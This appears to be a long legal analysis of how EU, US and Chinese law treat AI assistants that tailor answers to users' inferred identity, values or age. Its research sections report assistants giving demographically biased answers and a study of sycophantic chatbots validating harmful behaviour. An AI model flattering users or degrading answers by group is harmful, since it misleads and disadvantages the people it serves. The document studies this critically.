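EU equality law allows an assistant to treat groups of users differently unless the law protects the trait that distinguishes them and one group is worse off. For services, EU-wide protection covers only race, ethnic origin and sex. If an assistant gives religious users poorer advice than others, its maker may be breaking data protection law, but usually not an EU equality directive. EU law pushes companies to treat users differently by age, because its standards of protection are higher for children than for adults.

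### Direct and indirect discrimination

Directive 2000/43 defines direct discrimination as treating one person "less favourably" than another in a comparable situation because of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage. A company can defend such a practice by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. There is almost no such defense for direct discrimination.

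In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an electricity company that put meters six to seven meters up on pylons in districts where mostly Roma people lived, but at 1.7 meters in other districts. CHEZ said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court held that this was direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept the practice because most residents were Roma. Even if CHEZ had chosen the districts only because tampering was common there, the practice could be indirect discrimination, because it affected a much larger proportion of Roma than of other people.

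An assistant that guesses a user is Roma and gives a poorer answer for that reason discriminates directly. If it adapts only to writing style, but gives poorer answers to styles that are more common among Roma, it may discriminate indirectly. The company need not have intended either kind of discrimination, so an unplanned shift inside the model can be unlawful even if it is not profiling.

It is unclear whether discrimination is direct or indirect when the model's activations show that it has picked up on a user's ethnic origin but nobody told it to use that information. If a court treated that activation pattern as the reason the user got a poorer answer, it would find direct discrimination, and the company could not defend itself by arguing that adaptation makes the assistant more helpful on average.

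### Which groups the directives protect

| Ground | At work | In services |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnic origin | Directive 2000/43 | Directive 2000/43 |
| Sex | Directive 2006/54 | Directive 2004/113, except media content, advertising and education |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Directive 2000/78 | None |
| Political opinion | None | None |

A subscription chatbot is clearly a service, and a free one paid for by advertising probably is too. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) describes a ruling that social housing can be a service under Directive 2000/43, even though non-profit landlords provide it at reduced rents. In a sex discrimination case, a company could argue that an assistant's answers are media content. That argument is weak when the assistant gives private advice, which resembles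 a consultation more than a newspaper article.

Directive 2000/78 covers recruitment, so an employer's chatbot may not treat applicants worse because of their religion or age. It also covers access to vocational guidance, which an app that sells career coaching may well provide. If so, the directive would protect the app's Muslim and older users. It is less certain that a general assistant provides vocational guidance when someone asks whether to leave a job.

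The Court of Justice has held that "religion or belief" in this directive does not include political beliefs. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does list political opinion as a protected ground, but it mainly binds EU institutions and member states applying EU law. The Charter still matters for ChatGPT because the DSA's risk assessment must cover the Charter's right to non-discrimination.

In July 2008, the European Commission proposed a "horizontal" directive to extend protection from discrimination in services to cover religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. All member states must agree, and after 18 years they still have not. The Commission planned to withdraw the proposal in 2025 but kept it because Parliament and most governments supported it, according to its *Letter to Ministers*. Three delegations still had general reservations that November, according to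 the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025). In June, Euronews (2025) had named Czechia, Germany and Italy as the opponents.

Ireland made agreement on the proposed Horizontal Equal Treatment Directive one of its goals when it took over the Council presidency in July 2026, according to EPR's *Irish Presidency to Promote Employment of Persons with Disabilities* (2026). In *The EU's Horizontal Equal Treatment Directive*, Devuyst (2025) suggests that willing states go ahead without the others through "enhanced cooperation". Either way, the directive would not cover political opinion.

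Some national laws already go further. Belgium's anti-discrimination act of 2007 covers services and protects political belief as well as the four grounds in the EU proposal. Bulgaria's law, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in *CHEZ*, protects people's "personal situation" and covers traits that a person is only presumed to have. The same tailored answer can therefore be lawful in one member state and unlawful in another.

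### When is a different answer a worse one?

Two people can get different answers without either being worse off. The law also compares only people in comparable situations. Version A of the answer about family duty therefore rarely raises a problem, because a user who writes in the settings that family comes first has asked for something different from one who writes that career comes first. In version D, both users may have sent the same question, and the assistant itself introduced the difference.

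The clearest case of less favorable treatment is a less complete answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the options that models left out depended partly on the user's gender. If an assistant tells men about five ways to finance a business and women about three, the women are getting less from the same service. They would not have to show that the company infringed a separate legal right, because the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that condition in *CHEZ*. The court also held that indirect discrimination does not require any particular degree of seriousness.

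Tone is harder to judge. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) tested career advice for eight identity groups with 30 prompts each. The models never refused, and their replies were similar in length but differed in how positive they sounded and especially in how much they hedged. A court would struggle to say that a slightly warmer reply is better, since some people prefer a brisk one. Hedging can matter more, because an assistant that tells a man to ask for a raise but tells a woman she might consider it has given her weaker advice.

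Tone can also be degrading. In *CHEZ*, the practice was unfavorable partly because it was offensive and stigmatizing, and partly because it made the meters hard to read. An assistant that switched to childish language because a user seemed to belong to an ethnic minority could therefore breach Directive 2000/43 even if its answer contained every relevant fact.

Career advice that differs by sex may or may not be lawful. Suppose an assistant stresses family duty to women and ambition to men who ask the same question about a promotion. Even if each answer is sensible and some users like theirs, the women get a weaker argument for the better-paid job because of their sex, which looks like less favorable treatment. Showing that women in its data care more about family on average would not help the company much, since an average is weak evidence about the woman who is asking. A discrimination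 claim would be much weaker if the assistant mentioned the same options, pay and risks to everyone and varied only the order.

### Users assigned to the wrong group

Anelia Nikolova, who complained about the meters, ran a grocer's shop in one of the districts and was not Roma. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Directive 2000/43 still protected her, because it prohibits discrimination based on ethnic origin even when the victim does not have that origin.

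Wachter (2019), in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising*, applies the concept of discrimination by association to companies that group people by assumed interests. A company might say that it does not target members of an ethnic group, only people who seem interested in that group's culture. Wachter argues that the concept would stop companies from relying on that distinction. Misclassified people could bring a claim, and correctly classified people could do so without revealing their identity.

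This reasoning suits assistants well because their guesses about users are often wrong. *CHEZ* differs somewhat, since Nikolova suffered alongside her Roma neighbors, whereas an assistant may misjudge one user in private. The Court's emphasis on the reason for the treatment should still apply to both situations.

Discrimination by association does not add new protected grounds. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Public at risk of discrimination from online behavioural advertising* gives the example of advertisers guessing someone's sexual orientation, possibly wrongly, from their circle of friends. If an assistant made the same guess and gave that person worse consumer advice, the EU directives would not protect them, although national law might. Wachter adds that algorithms create groups that no equality law recognizes, such as people with similar browsing habits.

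### What researchers have measured

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) used another model to compare ChatGPT's replies to the same requests under different user names. It reported that fewer than 1% of the differences caused by names reflected a harmful stereotype. But a name is only one of many clues to a person's identity, and an answer can be less favorable without being stereotyped.

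Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took 8,011 real chats by 1,396 people who had reported their own demographic details. They placed each whole chat before the same set of questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. They designed the questions so that the answer should not depend on who was asking. They measured how likely two openly available models, Llama3 and Qwen3, were to answer yes or, for the salary questions, what salary they suggested.

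In some subjects, the models' answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and white users, or between women and men. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they were eligible for benefits, and less likely to tell older people to see a doctor. They suggested lower salaries to users who were not white, though the largest average gap between any two groups was just over $400. Some differences went the other way. For example, most groups of non-white users were more likely than white users to be told to see a doctor.

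These results do not show that half of all answers change in ways that matter. For medicine and law, the researchers chose the questions on which each model was least certain, which makes a shift easier to detect. Many of the chats were about values or controversial subjects, so the models may have reacted to users' opinions as well as their identity. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the study cannot separate the effect of ethnicity from that of region. For a claim of indirect discrimination, however, the outcome for users matters more than what caused it.

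More recent work casts doubt on any simple measure of how a model treats a group. Tonneau (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found that different cues for the same group changed a model's answers in only partly overlapping ways. Both the size and the direction of the gap between groups depended on the cue. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that, on one set of questions, the average difference between users aged 35 to 54 and those over 55 was 0.009 when users stated their age and −0.019 when the model saw a conversation history written by a person. Both differences were statistically significant, despite having opposite signs.

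*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) investigates how conversation topics can also serve as proxies for identity. It cites a 2024 finding that models gave fewer factual answers after reading biographies of people with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. Education is not a protected ground, but poorer answers for people with weaker English could amount to indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin.

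### Proving a difference

A user sees only their own answer, so they can hardly know whether someone else got a better one. Directive 2000/43 helps by shifting the burden of proof. Once a user establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the company must prove that there was none.

Situation testing, in which two testers who differ in only one trait make the same request, can establish such facts. The European Commission found that 16 member states allow it as evidence but that it is rarely used online. An assistant should be easier to test than a landlord, because testers can repeat the same request hundreds of times. Given Tonneau's findings, they should signal the trait in several ways, because a company could counter a result based on names with a contrary one based on conversation histories.

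Access to a model's written reasoning would also help testers, because a user's nationality may influence an answer that never mentions it. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), a study of coding help, found that references to the user's nationality were 21.6 percentage points less common in the final answers than in the reasoning.

### Testing for bias needs sensitive data

A company needs to know its users' ethnicity to check whether its assistant treats ethnic groups equally, but Article 9 of the GDPR generally bans companies from processing that information. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, which excluded most general assistants.

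Regulation 2026/1744, in force since July 27, 2026, added Article 4a to the AI Act, which lets more companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The article covers companies that provide or deploy any AI system or model, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The Commission had wanted to allow this use whenever it was necessary, but Parliament and the Council restored the stricter test of "strict necessity". The EU's data protection authorities had asked for that test in January, the National Law Review reports.

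Under a strict test, a company should first try methods that need no real person's data, such as invented accounts. The research on cues gives it good reason to argue that these are not always enough, because an invented user with a typical name may not reveal how the assistant treats real members of the group. If the company does need real data, asking volunteers for their ethnicity, as the survey behind Kearney and colleagues' data did, is less intrusive than having a model guess every user's ethnicity. Article 4a also does not authorize a company to reuse the labels to personalize answers.

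### Why the ban on social scoring rarely fits

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behavior or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The ban applies only if the resulting score leads to detrimental treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behavior, or that occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

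A value profile has some of these features, since it scores a person's characteristics and may draw on months of chats. But using the profile to make advice more useful is not normally detrimental treatment, and a guess made within a single session hardly counts as evaluation over time.

The ban in Article 5(1)(c) could apply if a company scored users on how agreeable they were in casual chats and had its assistant give low scorers vaguer answers about housing benefits. Because the ban does not depend on a protected ground, it would also cover a score based on users' political remarks. This makes it one of the few EU rules against giving people worse service because of their politics, though it applies only in extreme cases.

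### When the law wants adaptation: age

Article 28 of the DSA requires online platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on this article describe self-declared age as unreliable. They recommend age estimation or stricter verification, depending on the risk, and advise platforms to base what they suggest to minors more on what those users explicitly ask for than on their behavior. Article 28 may not bind ChatGPT as a search engine, but Article 35 will, and it mentions age verification and parental controls as possible ways to reduce risks.

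Under Article 28(3) of the same law, platforms do not have to process additional personal data to assess whether a user is a minor. In a February 2025 statement, the EDPB said that age checks should not give companies new ways to identify, locate, profile or track people.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system considers signals such as how long an account has existed, when the user is active and the age they gave. If it estimates that someone is under 18, ChatGPT restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Adults it mistakes for minors can verify their age, for example with a selfie. OpenAI has to evaluate adults too in order to identify minors. This is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's warning about profiling unless the company uses the estimate only for protection.

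A system that estimates which users are minors can misjudge many adults even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system detects 90 of them but also flags 5% of the 900 adults. It then flags 135 people, and 45 of them, a third, are adults who get a more restricted service because of their presumed age. No EU directive forbids this, and under a national law that covers age, the company could probably justify it by the need to protect children, as long as the error is easy to correct.

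Protecting children does not explain every adaptation to age. In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler answers, with analogies, when they asked whether the US-Mexico border was secure. An analogy may help a 12-year-old, but Article 28 is no reason for a company to simplify a political answer for a 20-year-old voter.

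## What limits does United States law set?

United States law sets few limits on how an assistant adapts its answers, and most of them come from the states. Congress has passed privacy laws for particular kinds of information, such as credit reports, medical records and data about children under 13, but never one that governs profiling in general. Broad privacy bills stalled in 2022 and 2024, mainly because lawmakers disagreed about whether a federal law should replace stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. In June 2026, ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, was still urging Congress to adopt a national standard.

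The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promises not to infer its users' religion but its assistant infers it anyway, the FTC can treat the promise as deceptive. Without a false or misleading statement, the practice would have to be unfair, meaning that it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. An answer that stresses family duty will rarely meet that test. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the FTC warned companies in 2024 against exploiting the relationships people form with chatbots, but has since removed the warning from its website. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their states' consumer laws.

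### Rights that depend on a significant decision

About twenty states have general privacy laws, and nine states amended theirs in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025). Most of these laws let people opt out of profiling, but usually only if it contributes to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. These are decisions to provide or deny something important, such as a loan, housing, insurance, education, a job or health care. The GDPR's definition of profiling has no such condition. An assistant that advises a user to leave a job has not provided or denied anything, so the user usually cannot opt out of the profiling behind the advice.

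California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making in 2025, and companies already using it must comply from January 1, 2027. Consumers will get advance notice, a right to learn how a company used the technology in their case and, with some exceptions, a right to opt out. But the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and only decisions about finance, housing, education, work or health care. Earlier drafts also covered profiling for behavioral advertising, but the agency dropped that provision.

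Connecticut widened its opt-out right on July 1, 2026. The right now covers any automated decision with significant effects, according to *Fragmentation of Privacy Requirements Accelerates as Four States Amend Nascent Laws* (2025). The earlier law covered only solely automated decisions, so a company could avoid the opt-out by adding a human to the process.

In Minnesota, people can also challenge the result. Nixon Peabody's *Practical guidance for organizations navigating US state privacy law requirements* (2026) explains that they may ask what they could have done to get a different decision, review the data behind it, and have it reevaluated if those data were wrong. Connecticut has added a similar right.

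| State | Rights over automated decisions with significant effects | Condition for using sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| California | Notice, access and opt-out, from January 1, 2027 | Users can limit some uses |
| Colorado | Opt-out, plus notice and human review from January 1, 2027 | Consent, with a narrow exception for some inferences |
| Connecticut | Opt-out, and a right to contest the result | Consent |
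| Minnesota | Opt-out, and a right to contest the result | Consent |
| Maryland | Opt-out if the decision is solely automated | Strictly necessary for a product or service the user requested |

Colorado's new law on automated decisions mentions chatbots of this kind, but mostly to exempt them. The state had passed a broader AI act in 2024, which required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. xAI challenged that act, and a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed the narrower replacement on May 14. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the lawsuit could still delay the new law.

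The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not cover technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in natural language, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends it for use in a consequential decision and its use policy prohibits such use. A general assistant that gives religious and secular users different career advice is therefore exempt if its maker has written such a policy, but an employer that configures the same assistant to rank job applicants is not. The act also excludes search and "differentiated product recommendations" from its definition of a consequential decision.

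When a system covered by the Colorado act contributes to an adverse decision, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days. The person affected can correct factual errors and, where commercially reasonable, ask for human review. But the act does not require companies to correct "opinions, predictions, scores". A job applicant could correct a wrong address, for example, but perhaps not a wrong guess about their commitment to the job.

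Some duties apply even without a significant decision. Colorado, Connecticut, Minnesota and Maryland require companies to assess profiling in advance if it presents a foreseeable risk of certain harms, including unfair treatment and unlawful disparate impact. They also require an assessment for processing sensitive data. These duties can apply to an assistant that adapts its advice to a user's presumed religion. Companies give the assessments to the attorney general on request, but users do not normally see them.

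### Religion is on the lists and politics is not

The privacy laws of all five states treat data revealing racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation and citizenship as sensitive, but none lists political opinion. In Colorado, Connecticut and Minnesota, a company needs consent to record that a user is Catholic, but not to record that the same user is a Republican. California also treats philosophical beliefs and union membership as sensitive. A user could argue that a settled political outlook is a philosophical belief, but the statute does not define the term.

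California's definition of personal information includes inferences that a company draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behavior or attitudes. That comes close to describing a value profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who request their data are entitled to the inferences a company has generated about them. A Californian should therefore be able to see a stored score for a value such as tradition or achievement, unless an exception applies. Connecticut has made the same right explicit, as American Legal Blogger's *Connecticut, the Provisions State, Adds New Provisions to Its Privacy Law* (2025) describes.

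Colorado has the most detailed rule on inferences about users. Regulations under its privacy act define a "sensitive data inference" as one that a company makes from personal data and uses to indicate a listed trait, such as religious belief. The company needs consent unless the user is over 13, the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer, and the company deletes the inference and the underlying data within 24 hours, without sharing them or using them for any other purpose.

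California gives users less control. A company can use sensitive information without asking first, but users can tell it to limit that use to what an average consumer would expect from the service. This right covers only information that the company processes to infer characteristics about someone. It applies when an assistant deduces a user's faith to tailor its advice, but not when it leaves nuts out of a recipe because the user mentioned an allergy.

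Maryland is stricter. Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* lists Maryland and Minnesota as states with unusual or more rigorous requirements. In Maryland, a company may collect or process sensitive data only if strictly necessary to provide a specific product or service the user requested, even if the user consents. An app that prepares Catholic devotions could meet this test. A general assistant would struggle to, because it can give career advice without knowing the user's religion.

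### The answer about family duty in the five states

Version A of the answer is based on what the user wrote in the settings. If the user wrote only that family comes first, this is ordinary personal data, and none of the five laws restricts its use much. If the user wrote that their Catholic faith comes first, the company holds sensitive data. In the three consent states, typing this into a settings field may not count as consent by itself, because consent has to be specific and informed. The company can fix this by asking for consent next to the field. In Maryland, it could argue that following the user's instruction is the service the user requested.

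In version B, the user can ask to see and delete the saved note. A note about duty to parents needs no special consent, but a note that the user attends Mass every Sunday needs it in the consent states. Version C has the fewest restrictions because the assistant uses a remark about family only in the conversation where the user made it. If the assistant keeps the chat log afterward, the usual rights of access and deletion apply.

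Version D classifies the user as a religious conservative. Colorado requires consent for the guess about religion, because a reasonable user would not expect a remark about a church supper to affect advice about a job, but it does not require consent for the guess about conservatism. A company could drop the religious label and keep the political one, and its answers might hardly change. It is also unclear whether a company has made an inference under the Colorado rule if the guess exists only in the model's activations.

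### Chatbot laws

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 chatbot laws that 15 states had enacted by mid-2026. Most deal with self-harm, sexual content for minors, therapy, or telling users that they are talking to a machine. None of the tracker's categories covers adapting answers to the user's values.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. A general assistant with memory might fit this definition. The company must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. It must also remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is artificial at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not restrict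 what the chatbot may infer about users.

New York's companion law defines an AI companion partly as a system that retains information from earlier sessions to personalize its interactions. The law requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users, at the start and every three hours, that they are not talking to a person. If a company does both, the law does not limit how much it personalizes.

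Utah's HB 452 limits tailoring more directly, but only for mental health chatbots and only in advertising. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the supplier may not use what a user types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. If a user mentions feeling guilty about a parent, the chatbot cannot use that remark to advertise a nursing home, but it can still use the remark to change the tone or values of its advice. The ban is stricter in one way than the EU's ban on targeting with sensitive data, because it covers everything the user types, including remarks that reveal no sensitive trait.

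Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws in March 2026. Both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Gluck (2026) writes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that both laws go beyond California's SB 243 by regulating how chatbots keep users engaged. Washington's was the only enacted law that Gluck and Fryc marked as addressing sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users.

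### California's limits on memory for children

California's SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law, comes closest of the 2026 laws to restricting personalization itself. It became law on September 10, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyzes the bill as it stood on June 25, before the final amendments. That version required companion chatbots to run in "ephemeral mode" for children by default from July 1, 2027, and to delete conversations within 48 hours. The chatbot could use earlier conversations only if a parent agreed.

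For users under 18, this would rule out version B unless a parent opted in. It would not rule out version C, and a chatbot could still guess a child's religion within a single conversation. It is less clear whether version A would be ruled out, because the bill defined persistent memory as the use of information from earlier conversations or "user inputs" in later ones, which could include a sentence in a settings field. The bill also required controls that let parents set preferences for the chatbot's interaction with their child, so a parent could perhaps choose the values that an assistant stresses to a 17-year-old.

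The June version also prohibited "excessively sycophantic" replies to children. It defined a reply as sycophantic if it validated the user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, and as excessively so if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. Endorsing whatever the user already believes to keep the conversation going might meet this definition, but stressing family duty because the user values it does not if the answer also mentions the drawbacks.

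The committee relied partly on a Stanford study in which AI answers validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did. After one conversation with a sycophantic assistant, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and more convinced that they were right. This is good evidence for regulating flattery, but the study did not test whether an assistant that adapts to a user's value profile has the same effect.

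### Who is liable for a tailored answer?

Users may also sue under general rules on negligence and defective products. Internet companies have usually defended against such suits by citing Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a social network is not normally liable for its users' posts.

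An assistant's maker has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection for the assistant's answers, because its own system writes them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, but the Court has not decided the question. Section 230 is more likely to protect the assistant's choice of web pages, because other people wrote those pages.

Zackery Nazario, 15, died while riding on top of a subway train. In *Nazario v. ByteDance*, his mother sued TikTok's owner and Meta over videos that their algorithms had shown him. In June 2025, a New York trial court refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. Pospis Law's *Section 230 Did Not Bar Claims Against TikTok & Meta* (2025) explains that the court distinguished earlier cases in which algorithms were neutral or responded to what users had done from the mother's allegation that the companies had targeted her son because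 of his age.

On that reasoning, recommendations based on a user's own choices are safer for a company than recommendations based on a demographic guess. Versions A and C resemble the first kind, and version D resembles the second. But the ruling decided only whether the case could continue, and the mother still had to prove the allegation. *'Subway Surfing' Death Suit Against TikTok, Meta Further Chips Away* (Brown, 2025) quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who cited the ruling as an example of courts reaching "counterintuitive conclusions" that Section 230 should prevent.

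A month later, the New York Appellate Division took a view more favorable to the companies in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Relatives of people killed in the 2022 shooting at a Buffalo supermarket had sued over the content that social media recommended to the gunman. According to Mondaq, the majority held that Section 230 barred the claims. The case then went to the state's highest court, where the New York Attorney General argued in a July *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) that federal law does not bar claims about addictive design.

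*Garcia v. Character Technologies* involves a product closer to an AI assistant, because the company's own chatbots produced the words at issue. A 14-year-old boy killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed most of his mother's claims to proceed. It rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred them at that stage, but left open whether the defense could succeed later. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court will not decide that question.

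The Future of Privacy Forum regards *Garcia* as a case more about a chatbot's personality than about personalization, a distinction that matters for anyone suing over tailored advice. A user who resigned and lost a pension after an assistant left out the financial risk would have to show that a design defect caused the loss. Evidence that the assistant mentions the risk to users with other profiles would help by showing that a safer answer was possible.

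### Is a tailored answer protected speech?

A state that banned assistants from giving religious users different advice would face a First Amendment challenge. A company could argue that choosing what to stress is an editorial decision and that users have a right to receive the answer. If the law singled out certain subjects or viewpoints, a court would normally uphold it only if it was narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

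*Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court case, would help the company. Vermont had restricted the use of doctors' prescription records for marketing because drug companies relied on those records to tailor their sales pitches. The Court struck the law down, objecting that it restricted the information for one kind of speaker and message while leaving it available for many others.

Supporters of regulation can point to a question left open in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and ordering of posts under its own standards as protected expression, but did not decide whether this also applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. If nobody at a company chose the values that appear in an assistant's answer, it is harder to say whose opinion the answer expresses. In 2025, a federal appeals court also declined to block the main restrictions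 in a California law on personalized feeds for minors, because it could not assume that every such feed is expressive.

These cases suggest that a state law is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it regulates how companies handle data than if it regulates what an assistant may tell people. Colorado's consent rule for sensitive inferences avoids much of the problem in *Sorrell* because it applies to many kinds of business and does not depend on the message. A rule requiring every assistant to give equal weight to duty and ambition would be much more vulnerable.

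### Equal service online

Federal law on public accommodations, meaning businesses open to the public, does little to limit tailored answers. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination based on race, color, religion or national origin, but it lists physical places such as hotels, restaurants and theaters, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to online services. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers more kinds of business, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether a website needs a connection to a physical place to be covered. Federal laws on housing, credit and employment can also apply, for example if an assistant steers home buyers toward different neighborhoods because of their race.

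California's Unruh Civil Rights Act reaches further, covering "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever" and protecting traits including sex, race, religion, disability and sexual orientation. California's Supreme Court has applied it to an online business. The act also protects people whom a business wrongly believes to have one of these traits, so a user whom an assistant mistakes for a Muslim could bring a claim.

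In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a 48-year-old woman alleged that Facebook had withheld some insurance advertisements from her because of her age and sex. A California appeals court let her claim proceed under the Unruh Act and held that Section 230 did not bar it, because Facebook had designed and used the targeting tools. An assistant that mentions more ways to finance a business to men than to women could face a similar claim.

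Claims under the act generally require intentional discrimination. A company acts intentionally if it instructs its assistant to adapt to a user's presumed sex. Intent is much harder to show for unplanned shifts, like the lower salary suggestions that Kearney and colleagues measured, even if users lose just as much. California's list of protected traits does not include political affiliation, but the District of Columbia's human rights law does. A company in the District that gave Republicans less complete answers than Democrats could therefore be breaking local law.

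### What the federal government may buy

President Donald Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be ideologically neutral and truthful about facts. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the order's principles into their contracts and to get basic documentation about each model from its supplier.

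The exception seems to allow some adaptation. In version A, the official prompts the judgment by writing a preference into the settings. In version C, the official probably does so by making a remark earlier in the conversation. Version B is defensible if the official can easily see which note shaped the answer. Version D relies on a hidden guess about the official's politics, which satisfies neither part of the exception.

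The order concerns what the developer builds into the outputs, and an answer slanted toward the reader's presumed party is still slanted, even if the assistant adapts equally to conservatives and progressives. A supplier could argue more strongly that the assistant favors no ideology if only its tone changes. An unintended shift may fall outside the neutrality rule because the developer did not build it in, but it could still breach the truthfulness rule if it changed the facts in the answer. The order does not apply to the assistants that companies sell to the public.

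### Attempts to override state law

The Trump administration also wants to limit state regulation. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal those laws, which only Congress or the courts can override.

A House draft from June 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Neither draft has become law.

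The effect of either on value-personalized assistants would depend on which laws Congress counts as AI laws. Colorado's act on automated decisions and the chatbot laws would be the most likely to be overridden. The general privacy laws apply to companies whether or not they use AI, so their requirements on consent for religious data and access to inferences might survive. If they did not, users in most states would have to rely mainly on the FTC and the courts.

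## How do China, South Korea and the United Kingdom differ?

Of the three countries, only China imposes a general duty to offer users an option that ignores their personal characteristics. It is also the only one that prescribes some of the values an assistant may express. The United Kingdom and South Korea regulate assistants that adapt their values to the user mainly through data protection law. All three countries restrict guesses about a user's religion much more tightly than notes about ordinary preferences.

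### China's opt-out

China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation took effect on March 1, 2022. Article 2 lists the kinds of algorithm they cover, and the first is "generative or synthetic–type", in Toner, Creemers and Webster's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). A system that writes new text can therefore be a recommender system under the Chinese wording, while European lawyers disagree about whether such a system can be one.

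Article 17 requires providers to offer a choice that does not target users' individual characteristics, or else a convenient way to switch the recommendation service off. This resembles the non-profiled option in Article 38 of the DSA, but it applies to providers of any size. Two other Chinese rules contain similar duties:

| Rule | When it applies | What users must get |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17 of the 2022 provisions | A service uses recommendation algorithms to provide information | An option not based on personal characteristics, or an off switch, and control over their tags |
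| Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law | A company uses automated decisions to push information or market products to individuals | An option not based on personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse |
| Article 42 of the network data regulation | A platform uses automated decisions to push information to individuals | An off switch for personalized recommendations, a way to refuse pushed information, and a way to delete their tags |

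The word "push" makes the second and third rules a poor fit for a chatbot, because a user who asks a question has requested the answer. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) likewise write in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview of Chinese AI rules for companies, that the 2022 provisions apply to services that push information, such as news feeds, short videos, search rankings and shopping.

The official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), supports a broader reading. Its definition uses the verb for providing information (提供), although the drafters used the verb for pushing it (推送) in other articles. Later rules also treat chatbots as at least partly covered by the provisions. Article 17 of the 2023 measures on generative AI, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires services that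 can influence public opinion to register their algorithms under the provisions' 2022 registration system. A company could reply that this cross-reference concerns only registration and would have been unnecessary if the provisions already applied in full.

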